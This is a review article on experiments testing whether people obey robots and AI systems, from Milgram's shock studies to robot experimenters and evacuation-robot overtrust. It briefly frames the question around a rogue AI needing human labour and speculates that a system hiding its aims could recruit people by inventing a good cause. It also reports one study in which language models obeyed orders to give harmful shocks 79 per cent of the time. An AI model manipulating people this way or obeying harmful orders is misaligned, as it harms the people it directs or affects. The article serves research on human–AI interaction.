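# Do people obey machines? Experimental evidence on human obedience to instructions from AI systems and robots

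## What obedience means and what Milgram's experiments showed

Research on obedience to machines spans psychology, robotics and the study of human–computer interaction. It examines how readily ordinary people follow instructions from a robot, an algorithm or a chatbot, including instructions that are against their own interests, harm another person or make no sense. This matters to employers who let software direct their staff. It also matters to people who work on AI safety, because a rogue AI (a system pursuing ends that its developers and operators have not authorised) would need people to do most physical work for it. Experiments on whether AI models themselves obey address a separate question.

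Obedience means doing what one is told because one believes the other party has the right to give orders, as when a driver pulls over for a police officer. Compliance is broader and covers doing what one is asked or told for any reason, as when someone signs a petition to get away from the person with the clipboard. Reliance means using a machine's advice or output in one's own decision, as when a commuter takes the route his satnav suggests. Overtrust means relying on a machine more than its known performance warrants. The commuter overtrusts his satnav if it has already sent him up two closed roads that morning and he follows it up a third without looking at the signs. These behaviours can look identical to an observer, since a person who does what a robot tells her may believe it has the right to give orders, or may just think it knows better.

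### The 1963 experiment

The reference point for research on obedience is a series of experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes one of them in detail. Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from the New Haven area for what they believed was a study of memory and learning, and paid each $4.50 for turning up. In the laboratory, each volunteer met an experimenter in a grey technician's coat, who was in fact a high-school biology teacher, and a confederate, a mild-mannered 47-year-old accountant who posed as a second volunteer. The two drew slips for the roles of teacher and learner. Both slips had "Teacher" written on them, so the real participant always got that role.

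The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room, fixed an electrode to his wrist and said that the shocks could be extremely painful but would do no permanent damage. The teacher sat at a shock generator with 30 switches, which went from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Their labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The teacher was given a sample shock of 45 volts, the only real one in the experiment. His task was to test the learner on a list of word pairs and to punish each mistake with a shock one step higher than the last, calling out the voltage before he pressed the switch.

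The learner got about three answers wrong for every one right. He made no protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then went silent. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher balked, the experimenter used four scripted prods in order: "Please continue", a statement that the experiment required it, a statement that going on was "absolutely essential", and "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

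Twenty-six of the 40 participants went all the way to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Of the 14 who refused to continue, five did so as soon as the pounding began, and the last held out until 375. Milgram had described the set-up in full to 14 Yale psychology students beforehand, and on average they expected 1.2 per cent of people to reach the end. Psychiatrists expected about one in a thousand, according to *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram's later account for general readers. Both groups greatly underestimated obedience when working from a description, which is a reason to be wary of confident guesses about whether people will obey machines.

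### What raised and lowered obedience

The 65 per cent figure comes from particular versions of Milgram's procedure. He ran 23 versions in all, and *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 in which obedience meant going to the top of the scale. Of the 740 participants in those versions, 43.6 per cent obeyed. The table gives the paper's counts for the versions most relevant here.

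| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner only pounds on the wall (the 1963 article) | 26 of 40 |
| Learner's cries come through the wall | 25 of 40 |
| Learner also complains of heart trouble | 26 of 40 |
| Heart-trouble version in a dingy office in Bridgeport, away from Yale | 19 of 40 |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
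| Two fellow teachers, both confederates, refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give opposite instructions | 4 of 20 |
| Learner is the teacher's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Teacher chooses the shock level himself | 1 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions behind | 15 of 40 |
| Another teacher presses the switches; the participant reads out the words | 37 of 40 |

Participants obeyed less when they were closer to the learner and when other people refused to continue. Obedience also fell when the experimenter left the room and participants could reach him only by telephone. In the pooled analysis, explicit direction had the largest effect. When nobody told participants to raise the voltage, 12 per cent reached the maximum, compared with 49 per cent in the other conditions. This is good evidence that most participants did not want to hurt the learner and continued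 because someone told them to.

In the last row of the table, people who did only a harmless-looking part of the procedure, while somebody else gave the shocks, almost never refused. Textbooks have given this result less attention than it deserves.

Prestige seems to have mattered less than is usually claimed. Obedience dropped only modestly in Bridgeport, and the setting had no reliable effect once Haslam and colleagues accounted for the other differences. In another version, the experimenter was called away and put a fellow volunteer (a confederate) in charge of the shock levels. Even though this man had no scientific standing, 11 of 20 participants still went to the end on his orders. The groups were small, though, some with only 20 people. Tape recordings also show that the experimenter often went beyond the four prods, so the pressure varied more than the published method suggests.

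### Why modern versions stop at 150 volts

Ethics committees no longer approve the full procedure. Milgram's participants sweated, trembled and dug their fingernails into their flesh, and he had to halt one session when a man's nervous laughter turned into a violent seizure. Researchers now usually stop at the tenth switch, 150 volts. In the versions where the learner could be heard, he first demanded to be let out at this point, and participants were most likely to refuse here. A large share of those who went past it continued to the end, so researchers can make a fair estimate of how many would have done so.

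The psychologist Jerry Burger introduced this limit in *Replicating Milgram* (2009), a partial repeat of the heart-trouble version. According to Uzelac and Yang's *Obedience to Authority*, he screened out people who might react badly, told the rest several times that they could leave and keep the money, and had a clinical psychologist play the experimenter. Seventy per cent went on past 150 volts, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's comparable condition, a difference that was not statistically significant. Unlike in Milgram's experiments, participants who first watched a confederate refuse obeyed as often as those who had not. This may be because Burger used one dissenter where Milgram used two.

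In a more recent replication, *Authority Knows No Gender*, Grzyb, Doliński and Cantarero (2025) assigned 80 volunteers in Poland to take orders from either a male or a female professor. Petrova (2026), in the PsyPost article *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication*, reported that 90 per cent obeyed the man through all ten switches and 88 per cent obeyed the woman. Nearly 800 internet users who only imagined the scene showed no difference either, though the Yale students' forecasts show that imagined answers are a poor guide to behaviour. So few people refused in the laboratory that the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the professor's sex.

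The 90 per cent figure is also less dramatic than it sounds, because all 40 men in Milgram's 1963 experiment reached 300 volts, twice as far. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) used the same ten switches in a related experiment but removed the learner's demand to be released, so participants heard cries of pain without ever having to override an explicit request to stop. Burger's 70 per cent comes from a harder test. Any estimate of what people today would do between 150 and 450 volts is still an extrapolation from the 1960s.

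### Did they believe it?

If participants saw through the deception, the experiments are weak evidence of willingness to harm. Milgram thought that nearly all of them believed it. When asked afterwards how painful the last shocks had been, they gave an average rating of 13.42 on a 14-point scale. But in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2019) examined an unpublished analysis from Milgram's archive by his assistant Taketo Murata. Murata had compared participants who fully believed the learner was in pain with those who had doubts. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, the believers gave lower shocks on average. According to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019), an earlier study of 91 conversations recorded straight after the sessions found that most obedient participants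 justified continuing by saying they believed the learner was not really being harmed.

A man who has just given 450 volts has a strong motive to say he never thought it dangerous, which weakens the conversations as evidence. The sweating and trembling are also weaker evidence that participants believed the shocks were real than they seem, because people can evidently be distressed by shocks they know are fake. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, had participants shock a computer-generated woman in virtual reality. All of them knew she was not real. Of the 23 who could see and hear her, 17 gave all 20 shocks, and the group's heart rates rose as the session went on.

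Better evidence comes from experiments that do not deceive participants. Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, reported that only 27 of the roughly 800 volunteers she had tested disobeyed, in studies that included orders to give another person real shocks. No ethics committee would allow shocks that endanger life, so her figure concerns causing pain and does not show what people would do at 450 volts. Still, it makes it hard to argue that obedience in the laboratory is mostly play-acting. Disbelief probably inflated Milgram's figures for obedience at the highest voltages without being the cause of obedience itself.

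Believing the shocks were safe is also different from believing they were fake. The experimenter had told participants that the shocks would cause no lasting damage, and some may have reasoned that Yale would not let a man come to harm. Those participants were trusting an authority to have made sure the procedure was safe. People who get instructions from a machine can make the same assumption that somebody responsible has checked.

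### Two explanations, and what they imply for machines

In 1974, Milgram settled on an explanation he called the agentic state. In his account, people normally act on their own behalf, but when they face an authority they accept, they can come to see themselves as carrying out another person's will and no longer feel responsible for the results.

The rival account, engaged followership, holds that people obey because they identify more with the authority's cause, in this case science, than with the victim. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) set out and tested this account in *Shock Treatment* (Alexander Haslam is not the Haslam who was first author of *Meta-Milgram*). The evidence they emphasise most is the fourth prod, the only one of the four that is plainly an order. Participants who heard it nearly always refused, which is hard to explain if they were in a state of submission. In their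 own study, 14 professional actors, each immersed in a character and told nothing of the design, went through restaged versions of the experiment. The more an actor identified with the experimenter relative to the learner, the higher the shocks he or she gave, but a study of so few people, all playing characters, is weak support for a general theory.

A virtual-reality study with 40 students bears more directly on the agentic state. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues, 2018) measured how loudly participants read out each answer option and found that they stressed the correct one, apparently to help the learner avoid the next shock. People who had stopped caring about the learner would not do this, so the result rules out the crudest version of Milgram's idea, in which the obedient person no longer thinks about the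 victim. The researchers called the result a refutation, but a person can pity someone and still feel that somebody else is responsible.

Grzyb and Dolinski defend the agentic state on roughly those lines. They argue that the fourth prod failed because it broke a promise that participants could leave at any time, and that a polite request from a professor already works as a command. They also cite recent work in which obedience was just as high when researchers presented the task as a commercial marketing test, which gave participants no scientific goal to identify with. This is some evidence against engaged followership, though its defenders could answer that people find other causes to serve. Grzyb and Dolinski concede that Milgram's fully obedient participants assigned only slightly more responsibility to the experimenter than to themselves, which counts against the agentic state.

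A third proposed explanation is that people continue because they dread a face-to-face confrontation. Completion rates averaged about 11 per cent when people could stop without one and 55 per cent when they could not.

All three accounts grew out of experiments with human experimenters, so their predictions about machines are inferences. On the agentic view, obedience depends on whether people grant the machine a right to command. If a university or an employer has visibly put it in charge, blunt orders should work, and people should afterwards hold the machine or its owners responsible. Without that standing, obedience should collapse. On the engaged followership view, obedience depends on whether people believe in the purpose. A chatbot with no authority could get users to do a great deal if they believed the task served something they valued, but bare commands would put them off. This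 is the more worrying prediction when a system conceals its real aim, because it is easier to invent a good cause than to gain a recognised position of authority. If people obey mainly because they dread confrontation, refusing a machine should be easy, at least when no human experimenter is watching.

The version of Milgram's experiment closest to taking orders from a machine used recorded instructions. Fifteen of 40 participants obeyed to the end, though nobody was in the room to be offended if they refused. But they had met the scientist and knew whose instructions they were following.

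## Experiments in which a robot gives the orders

Researchers have since put machines in the experimenter's place. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues at the University of Manitoba replaced Milgram's shocks with a tedious task. Participants changed the endings of file names from ".jpg" to ".png" by hand for up to 80 minutes. The researchers said that the work would produce examples for machine-learning systems and that they wanted as many as each person would give. They also said three times, twice aloud and once in writing, that participants could stop whenever they liked. According to UM Today's *Aye, robot* (2014), the tasks also included singing at different pitches and clicking repeatedly on an icon.

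Half the participants worked under a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat, and the other half under a Nao, a 58 cm tall humanoid robot that sat on a desk and gestured as it spoke in a childlike voice. This was a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person, here in the next room, operates a machine that participants take to be autonomous. To cover for slow replies, the researchers warned participants that the robot needed "thinking time", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*.

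Whenever someone tried to stop, the experimenter gave the next of four prods, from "Please continue. We need more data" to "The experiment requires that you continue." Anyone who still wanted to stop after the fourth could leave. If someone gave in and later tried to stop again, the prods restarted from the first. The researchers left out Milgram's "You have no other choice", which had nearly always failed.

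When the man was in charge, 86 per cent of participants stayed for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46 per cent when the robot was. James Young and Derek Cormier, two of the researchers, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) that they had expected people to more or less ignore the robot. Instead, participants reasoned with it and proposed compromises, and many carried on with the files anyway. Some said afterwards that they had thought the robot might be broken. According to Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It*, 76 per cent regarded it as a legitimate authority, though they struggled to explain why, and they complained more crudely to it than to the man.

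The 46 per cent figure is hard to interpret on its own, because the experiment had no comparison group that could stop without being urged to continue. Some people would presumably have continued out of politeness or stubbornness. Others may have wanted to help the engineers, since the cover story was that the engineering department wanted its robot's intelligence tested. The 40-point gap between the actor and the robot is more reliable, but it may partly reflect a difference in their replies, because the operator deliberately made the robot's less varied.

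*Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) reported a follow-up series that compared the robot with a human, with robots of other shapes and with a robot that participants knew was remotely controlled. About half of participants again kept obeying a robot after saying they wanted to stop. Neither the robot's shape nor its apparent autonomy had a detectable effect. The researchers suggested that the robot's perceived authority mattered more.

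### Does it help to look human?

*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) tested this more directly, using robots that ran on their own programs with no hidden operator. Participants searched blurry radar images for hostile vehicles while a coach called Alex commented on each image. They were supposed to practise until they felt ready for a test, which did not exist. The first four times a participant asked to take the test, the coach urged more practice, and the fifth request ended the session. Every 25 images, participants saw an invented score just above the pass mark, so they had good reason to think they had practised enough.

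The researchers measured how long people kept working between their first request to stop and their fifth. The first study had 60 civilians from an American university campus, and the second had 91 cadets from the US Air Force Academy.

| Coach | Civilians: extra minutes | Civilians: extra images | Cadets: extra minutes | Cadets: extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 | 86 | 27.6 | 121 |
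| Nao (small humanoid) | 9.6 | 28 | 8.8 | 29 |
| Modified Roomba (disc-shaped floor robot) | 9.8 | 32 | 11.4 | 42 |
| Baxter (humanoid about six feet tall) | not used | not used | 7.8 | 33 |

People worked two to three and a half times as long for the human as for any robot. The time they worked did not differ reliably between robots, even though the Nao scored about 46 on a 100-point scale of human-likeness and the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner with a camera and a plastic shell, scored less than 1. The study detected no effect of Baxter's size. The cadets, whose training stresses obedience, did not work noticeably longer for robots than the civilians had.

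The coach's physical presence may have made people continue a little longer. In the first study, some participants had the coach beside them and others saw it on a live video link. Those with the coach in the room continued for 15.6 minutes on average, compared with 11.7 for those on video. The difference just missed statistical significance, and became significant only when the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practised beforehand.

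These results rule out a large effect of appearance but not a modest one, because each civilian group had only ten people. The robots also shared one synthetic voice and one script, so the study tested little besides their looks. The human coaches also had some advantages. In the first study, the coach was one of the paper's authors. In the second, she was a fourth-year cadet and most participants were first-years, so part of the extra 16 to 20 minutes they gave her may have been deference to a senior. As in Manitoba, there was no group without a coach, and a conscientious person might practise for another ten minutes without encouragement. Still, the participants coached by robots did genuine work, finding targets as accurately as those with a human coach.

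### A robot that orders electric shocks

Participants who renamed files or studied radar images gave up only their time. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) used the shortened version of Milgram's procedure to test whether people would hurt someone on a robot's orders. Twenty people in Poland took instructions from a humanoid robot and 20 from a professor. The learner, an actor, sat in the next room. The researchers screened out anyone likely to know Milgram's work, and sessions ended at the tenth switch, labelled 150 volts.

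According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 18 of the 20 people in each group pressed all ten switches, whether a professor or a robot gave the orders. The two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth. Konrad Maj, who supervised the experiment, said that to the team's knowledge it was the first to show people willing to harm another person because a robot told them to.

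The study supports that claim. The paper's other conclusion, that it made no difference whether a professor or a robot gave the orders, goes further than 40 participants allow. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a range around a proportion from a small sample, shows how much room there is for error:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed proportion (0.9), n is the number of people (20) and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval for the true rate of obedience to the robot is 70 to 97 per cent, as is the interval for the professor. When the two intervals are combined, the true rate for the professor could be anywhere from about 21 percentage points higher than the rate for the robot to 21 points lower.

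The experiment shows that obedience to a robot can be high, but it was too small to establish that people obey a robot as much as a professor. Eighteen of 20 people obeyed the professor. Fisher's exact test, the usual choice for groups this small, would have found a significant difference at the 5 per cent level only if 11 or fewer had obeyed the robot. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 90 to 75 per cent, the researchers would have needed about 100 people in each group.

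### Why did more people obey when the task was harmful?

Surprisingly, fewer than half the participants in Manitoba finished renaming files for a robot, while nine in ten in Poland gave electric shocks for one. Human experimenters obtained obedience from 86 per cent of participants in Manitoba and 90 per cent in Poland, so the type of task seems to have mattered little when a person was in charge. These figures don't explain why the robot did so much worse than the human in Manitoba and just as well in Poland.

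The most likely reason is that ten switches are too easy a test. Every participant in Milgram's 1963 experiment went past the tenth switch, and about nine in ten reached it in the later Polish study of male and female professors. If nearly everyone obeys regardless of who gives the orders, the procedure cannot show which authority is weaker. People might disobey a robot sooner than a professor at 200 or 300 volts, where Milgram's participants had more to object to, but the procedure stops at 150 volts.

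The two procedures also gave people different opportunities to stop. Participants in Manitoba had 80 minutes in which to lose patience and could quit at any moment, while those in Poland had only ten presses to complete, each slightly worse than the last. The Manitoba instructions also let participants decide how much data to give, so stopping was part of the task, whereas stopping in Milgram's procedure means breaking off a lesson halfway through.

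Participants may also have assumed, as some of Milgram's perhaps did, that the university would not let anyone come to harm. That would make the shocks feel safer without giving the robot more authority. The experiments were also conducted ten years apart on two continents, with different robots and different kinds of volunteer.

Psychological explanations come only after those. Dread of confrontation fits the dull tasks best. Participants who swear at a robot presumably find it less awkward to defy than a man in a lab coat, and this alone could produce the gaps in Manitoba and in Haring's studies. It does not explain the Polish result, unless the test there was too easy for the gap to appear. People may also find it easier to hand over responsibility for a harmful act than for a boring one, which experiments on felt responsibility examine separately. To decide between these accounts, researchers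 would have to run both tasks with the same robot, the same prods and the same pool of volunteers. Until someone does, the comparison is not evidence that people are more willing to harm others than to do boring work when a robot gives the orders.

### Guards and punishers

Getting people to obey is harder for a robot guard than for a robot experimenter, because the people it instructs never agreed to take part in anything. The evidence on robot guards is also thinner and less consistent. *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, by Agrawal and Williams, examined obedience to a robot in a field study. According to a short review in McClurg (2025), *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, people complied more often with a robot acting as a security guard when they saw it as more human-like. This seems to conflict with Haring's results, but how human-like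 a robot seems is different from its actual shape. People who were already inclined to obey the guard may also have been inclined to see it as human.

People seem unwilling to accept punishment from a robot. McClurg cites work by Jois and Wagner in which people were less likely to comply with punishments that a robot administered, and may not have accepted its right to punish. If people don't accept a robot guard's penalties, it has to rely on being noticed. *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, by Chang, Rea and colleagues, describes a robot that patrolled and watched over food. About nine in ten people noticed it, and it discouraged them from taking food, but around a tenth took some even though they knew it was watching. A person who sat there quietly was a better deterrent. People ignored another robot, which asked them to keep a safe distance from each other.

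Giving a robot more authority does not reliably increase compliance either. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes an experiment in which Shane Saunderson varied the role of Pepper, a humanoid robot. In one condition, Pepper called participants into the room and ran the session alone. In the other, Saunderson was in charge and introduced Pepper as his helper. Most people were visibly uncomfortable at first when they found Pepper in charge. McClurg's review reports that participants were more likely to comply with the robot when it had no authority. But the review also cites an experiment by Sembroski and colleagues in which people complied more with a robot they thought had greater authority than the experimenter. In another, by Hou and colleagues, people followed whichever teammate had authority, human or robot.

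Some of the disagreement probably arises because "authority" can describe a robot that runs an experiment, one that outranks a human colleague or one that hands out penalties. Accepting the first kind commits a participant to very little. The request also matters. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, showed 46 people videos of two robots and asked whether they would do as the robot said. One was a semi-humanoid whose broad shoulders made it look like a policeman or a guide. The other was a small box on wheels. When asked for identification, 25 per cent said they would give it to the semi-humanoid and 38 per cent to the box. When asked to unplug another robot's internet cable, 66 per cent said they would do it for the semi-humanoid and 88 per cent for the box. Some participants liked the small robot because it was cute and did not seem threatening. These were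 only statements about what people would do, but they give designers little reason to think that people will obey a robot as they would a policeman just because it is built like one.

### Whose orders are they?

A more basic problem with all the experiments that use a robot experimenter or coach is that participants who obey the robot may really be obeying the researchers. A university researcher brought the robot in and told participants what it was there to do. Following its instructions may therefore be like following a warehouse rota on a screen, where the worker is obeying the manager who put it there.

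The Manitoba study shows signs of this. According to Vice, the robot ended each session by announcing that it would let the lead researcher know, and several participants seemed uneasy or ashamed when they heard this. One begged the robot not to tell him and said they had not wanted to stop the research. That participant was worried about a human scientist and treated the robot as his messenger. The research team also described a "deflection of the authority role from the robot to a person". Some participants had also realised that someone was controlling the robot remotely.

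Geiskkovitch and colleagues came close to testing whether people obey robots because of the human behind them. They compared an apparently autonomous robot with one under remote control. If the human matters, making that person's role obvious might be expected to increase obedience, but the researchers found no such effect. The human may not matter, or participants may assume that someone is behind the robot in either case. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a university was running both sessions.

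Haring and colleagues call their robots' authority "delegated", meaning that the experimenter gave it to them. They also suggest that participants may not have fully accepted this authority, since several complained that the coach's feedback did not help them learn. If so, a robot can lose delegated authority by doing its job badly.

Two recent studies tried to separate a robot's influence from that of the people behind it, both by asking people what they would do. In a separate part of their work, Weerawardhana and colleagues described three situations to 50 people online, then asked whether their answers would change if they knew that a relevant specialist, such as a security guard or a maintenance officer, had deployed the robot. The share willing to hand over identification rose from 26 to 38 per cent, and the share willing to unplug the cable rose from 32 to 44 per cent. The share willing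 to follow the robot in a fire was already 94 per cent and rose only to 96. One participant pointed out that the robot could be lying about who had sent it. This is the most direct evidence that the person behind a robot lends it some of its influence, but it is weak, because each participant answered first without the specialist and then with one, which makes it fairly obvious what the researchers hope to hear.

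Chang and colleagues instead tried to give a robot authority of its own. They argue that earlier robots had authority only because a human researcher had introduced them as an experimenter or a coach. They showed 942 people in Taiwan videos of a Pepper robot guiding a visitor around a history museum. In one version, the robot gave short, closed answers. In the other, it chatted freely, varied the speed of its replies, moved unevenly and commented on what the visitor was doing even with its back turned. These behaviors should make a robot seem more capable than expected. Participants then imagined themselves as the visitor and accepted or refused four requests, including one to donate 1,000 yen to robot research.

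People agreed to an average of 3.53 requests from the more capable-seeming robot and 3.42 from the other, a difference that barely reached significance. (The paper's counts for the individual requests imply averages of 3.66 and 3.54, so the exact figures are uncertain, though the gap is about the same.) But people reported feeling less authority in the room with the more capable robot, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. The answers are also hard to trust, because 464 of the 470 people who saw that version agreed to give the money, but none of them actually had to pay. Participants' own explanations are the most useful evidence. Several said that the robot had the right to ask because it represented the museum, even though the researchers had tried to remove the institution behind the robot.

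Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa ran a version of Milgram's experiment in which ChatGPT, Gemini and other models played the teacher and received the orders, as he explains in CTech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*. He found that 79 per cent went to the top of the scale. This result concerns how models behave under instruction and has no bearing on whether people obey them.

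An experiment that separates obedience to a machine from obedience to its owners would have to vary whether a human or a machine gives the order, and independently vary whether the people in charge endorse it. The most informative group would get an order from a machine that nobody in charge has endorsed. For example, a robot that is in the building for some other purpose might tell participants to carry on after the experimenter has said that the session is over. Milgram's series included rough human equivalents. In one version two experimenters disagreed, and in another an ordinary volunteer took over giving the orders, although even that volunteer had the experimenter's approval. The design would also need a group that receives no order, which the Manitoba and Haring studies lacked, and about 100 people per group.

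A language model could play the machine's part without a hidden operator. It could also answer objections, whereas Haring's coaches stayed silent when a participant asked something outside the script. But if the model argues well, people may comply because they are persuaded, not because of its authority. Researchers could control for this by having a human deliver the same arguments word for word to another group.

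The laboratory setting is the hardest influence to remove from these experiments. Anyone who has signed a consent form knows that somebody approved the procedure, whatever the experimenter says about the robot. Avoiding this influence would require a test outside the laboratory, among people who do not know they are in an experiment, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to let such a test go beyond harmless requests.

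## Following faulty robots in emergencies and obeying odd requests

Following a robot's bad directions in a burning building could kill someone, a far greater risk than doing extra radar practice for a robot coach. People who follow an evacuation robot are relying on it more than obeying it, since they presumably care about whether it knows the way out and hardly at all about whether it has a right to command them. Engineers and psychologists have staged emergencies to find out how badly a robot can perform before people stop following it.

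### The fire alarm experiment

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide each volunteer to a conference room, either well or badly, and then staged a fire. Most of the volunteers were students, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, where one of the researchers worked. A hidden researcher steered the robot, which was brightly coloured and had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. It guided half of the 26 people in the main experiment competently. With the other half, it went into the wrong room and drove round in circles before finding the right one.

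While the participant filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article behind the closed door of the conference room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot stood in the smoke, lit up and pointing with its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The participant had come in by a different door, marked with exit signs.

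All 26 went where the robot pointed, including the 13 who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. When everyone in a sample does the same thing, the lower end of the Wilson interval is n ÷ (n + z²). For 13 people that is 77 per cent, so on a cautious reading at least three-quarters of people like these would follow a robot they had just seen fail. But the experiment cannot show that the errors made no difference. Everyone who had seen the robot perform well also followed it, which left no room for a difference between the groups to appear, much as in the Polish experiment where nearly everyone pressed all ten switches.

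The researchers then tested worse failures on small numbers of people. In one variant, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told the participant that it had broken down. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out during the emergency. Paul Robinette gave R&D World the totals for all 42 volunteers, and subtracting the main experiment's results leaves those for the 16 people in these variants.

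| | Followed the robot | Waited beside it | Left by the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploratory variants | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| All volunteers | 37 | 2 | 3 |

Most people shown the dark room did not leave the way they had come in. Some of them may have simply stood next to the robot, so this does not show that most people walked into the dark. Only 16 people were tested across several variants, which is enough to show that some people will follow a robot after an obvious failure but too few to estimate how many. The five people who did something other than follow the robot all came from these variants, which hints that people do react when a robot fails badly enough.

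Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, concluded that people seem to think robots "know more about the world than they really do", which may be why participants followed the robot. They may also have followed it because it pointed away from the smoke, which was in the hallway that led back to the entrance. The experiment had no group without a robot, so nobody knows how many people would have avoided the entrance anyway.

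It is also not obvious that following was foolish from where the participants stood. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, use a definition under which people overtrust a robot if they underestimate how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm would follow, or both. On that definition, someone could think the robot quite likely to be wrong and still do well to follow it. Write p for the chance that a route is bad and h for the harm if it is. Following makes sense when

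p(robot) × h(robot) < p(own choice) × h(own choice)

Participants could reasonably have thought that a robot unable to find a conference room might still have the fire exits stored correctly, though they would have been wrong about this one. Some participants' decision to follow it into a dark room is harder to justify.

### Why people on a screen had behaved differently

The result surprised the researchers because in their earlier on-screen simulations, people had not followed a robot that had guided them badly, as Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) recount in *The Development of Overtrust*. Robinette and Howard, in *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, had put 15 volunteers through seven simulated emergencies each, one without a robot and the others with one of two robot designs. Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, outline a later set of virtual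 experiments that compared an efficient robot with one that took a roundabout route. The order of events was nearly the same as in the smoke experiment. The robot led the participant to a room, an emergency began, the participant chose an exit and a survey followed.

Ullrich and colleagues suggest that danger explains the difference. People who feel their safety depends on the robot may trust it more, and may be glad to share the blame with it if things go wrong. This is plausible but untested, and danger also gives people a stronger reason to avoid a guide they know to be bad. There may be simpler explanations. A wrong turn in a simulation has no real consequences, so people can ignore the robot and look around, while someone in a corridor with an alarm going has to decide at once.

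A later comparison makes it less likely that the virtual setting alone was responsible. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a preregistered study that recreated an earlier physical evacuation experiment in virtual reality and compared how people behaved in the two. In both, a robot led participants to a place where they read an article until a fire alarm sounded, then tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit even though familiar ones were nearer. Participants' choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot closely matched between the two settings. Models of movement fitted to the virtual data also predicted where people would walk in the real building.

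So virtual reality can reproduce what people do in a staged evacuation. But the study varied the setting and not the robot's record, so it does not explain why people at a screen had abandoned a robot that performed badly. It also compared one experiment with another, so the results could have matched even if participants in both the physical and virtual versions suspected that the alarm was part of the study.

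### A guide that admits it is lost

In *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) explain that they turned to simulation because physical evacuations are expensive and difficult to run, especially when testing many factors. Researchers must also satisfy ethics committees that a convincing staged emergency will not injure anyone.

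Holbrook and colleagues designed their method to keep participants from feeling that they have to follow the robot. In the laboratory, a physical robot first presents the study to the participant as a way to collect opinions on possible new campus buildings. She then puts on a headset, sits in a swivelling chair and walks by sliding her feet. The virtual world opens in a copy of the laboratory, including the robot. In the first building, the robot gives a short tour, reminds her that she can go wherever she likes, tells her that she can use any visible exit at any time and lets her explore for two minutes.

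In the second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors. It then brings the participant to a room where, in one version of the emergency, she hears gunshots and screams and sees someone killed. A large whiteboard offers a good hiding place. The robot asks her to follow it, recommends hiding even though exits are close by, and finally tries to lead her towards a distant exit near the gunman, past exits she has seen other people escape through. In a comparison group, the robot announces that there is an emergency and switches off.

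Colin Holbrook and Tyler Marghetis of the University of California, Merced, led a large study of this kind, published in 2026 in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*. The robot lost its way and admitted its mistakes, but most participants then followed it into mortal danger, according to the Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026). *За роботом хоть в огонь*, in the Moscow-region newspaper Подмосковье сегодня, reports that the study had 298 students and that 59 per cent of those given dangerous directions followed them. The emergency was either a shooting or a fire, for which the researchers added a heater and the smell of smoke. When the robot switched itself off, people looked for safety on their own.

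That comparison group makes this better evidence than the 2016 experiment. It gives some reason to think that the robot led people into danger they would otherwise have tried to avoid. Participants were also reminded about the exits, so they probably knew they could leave.

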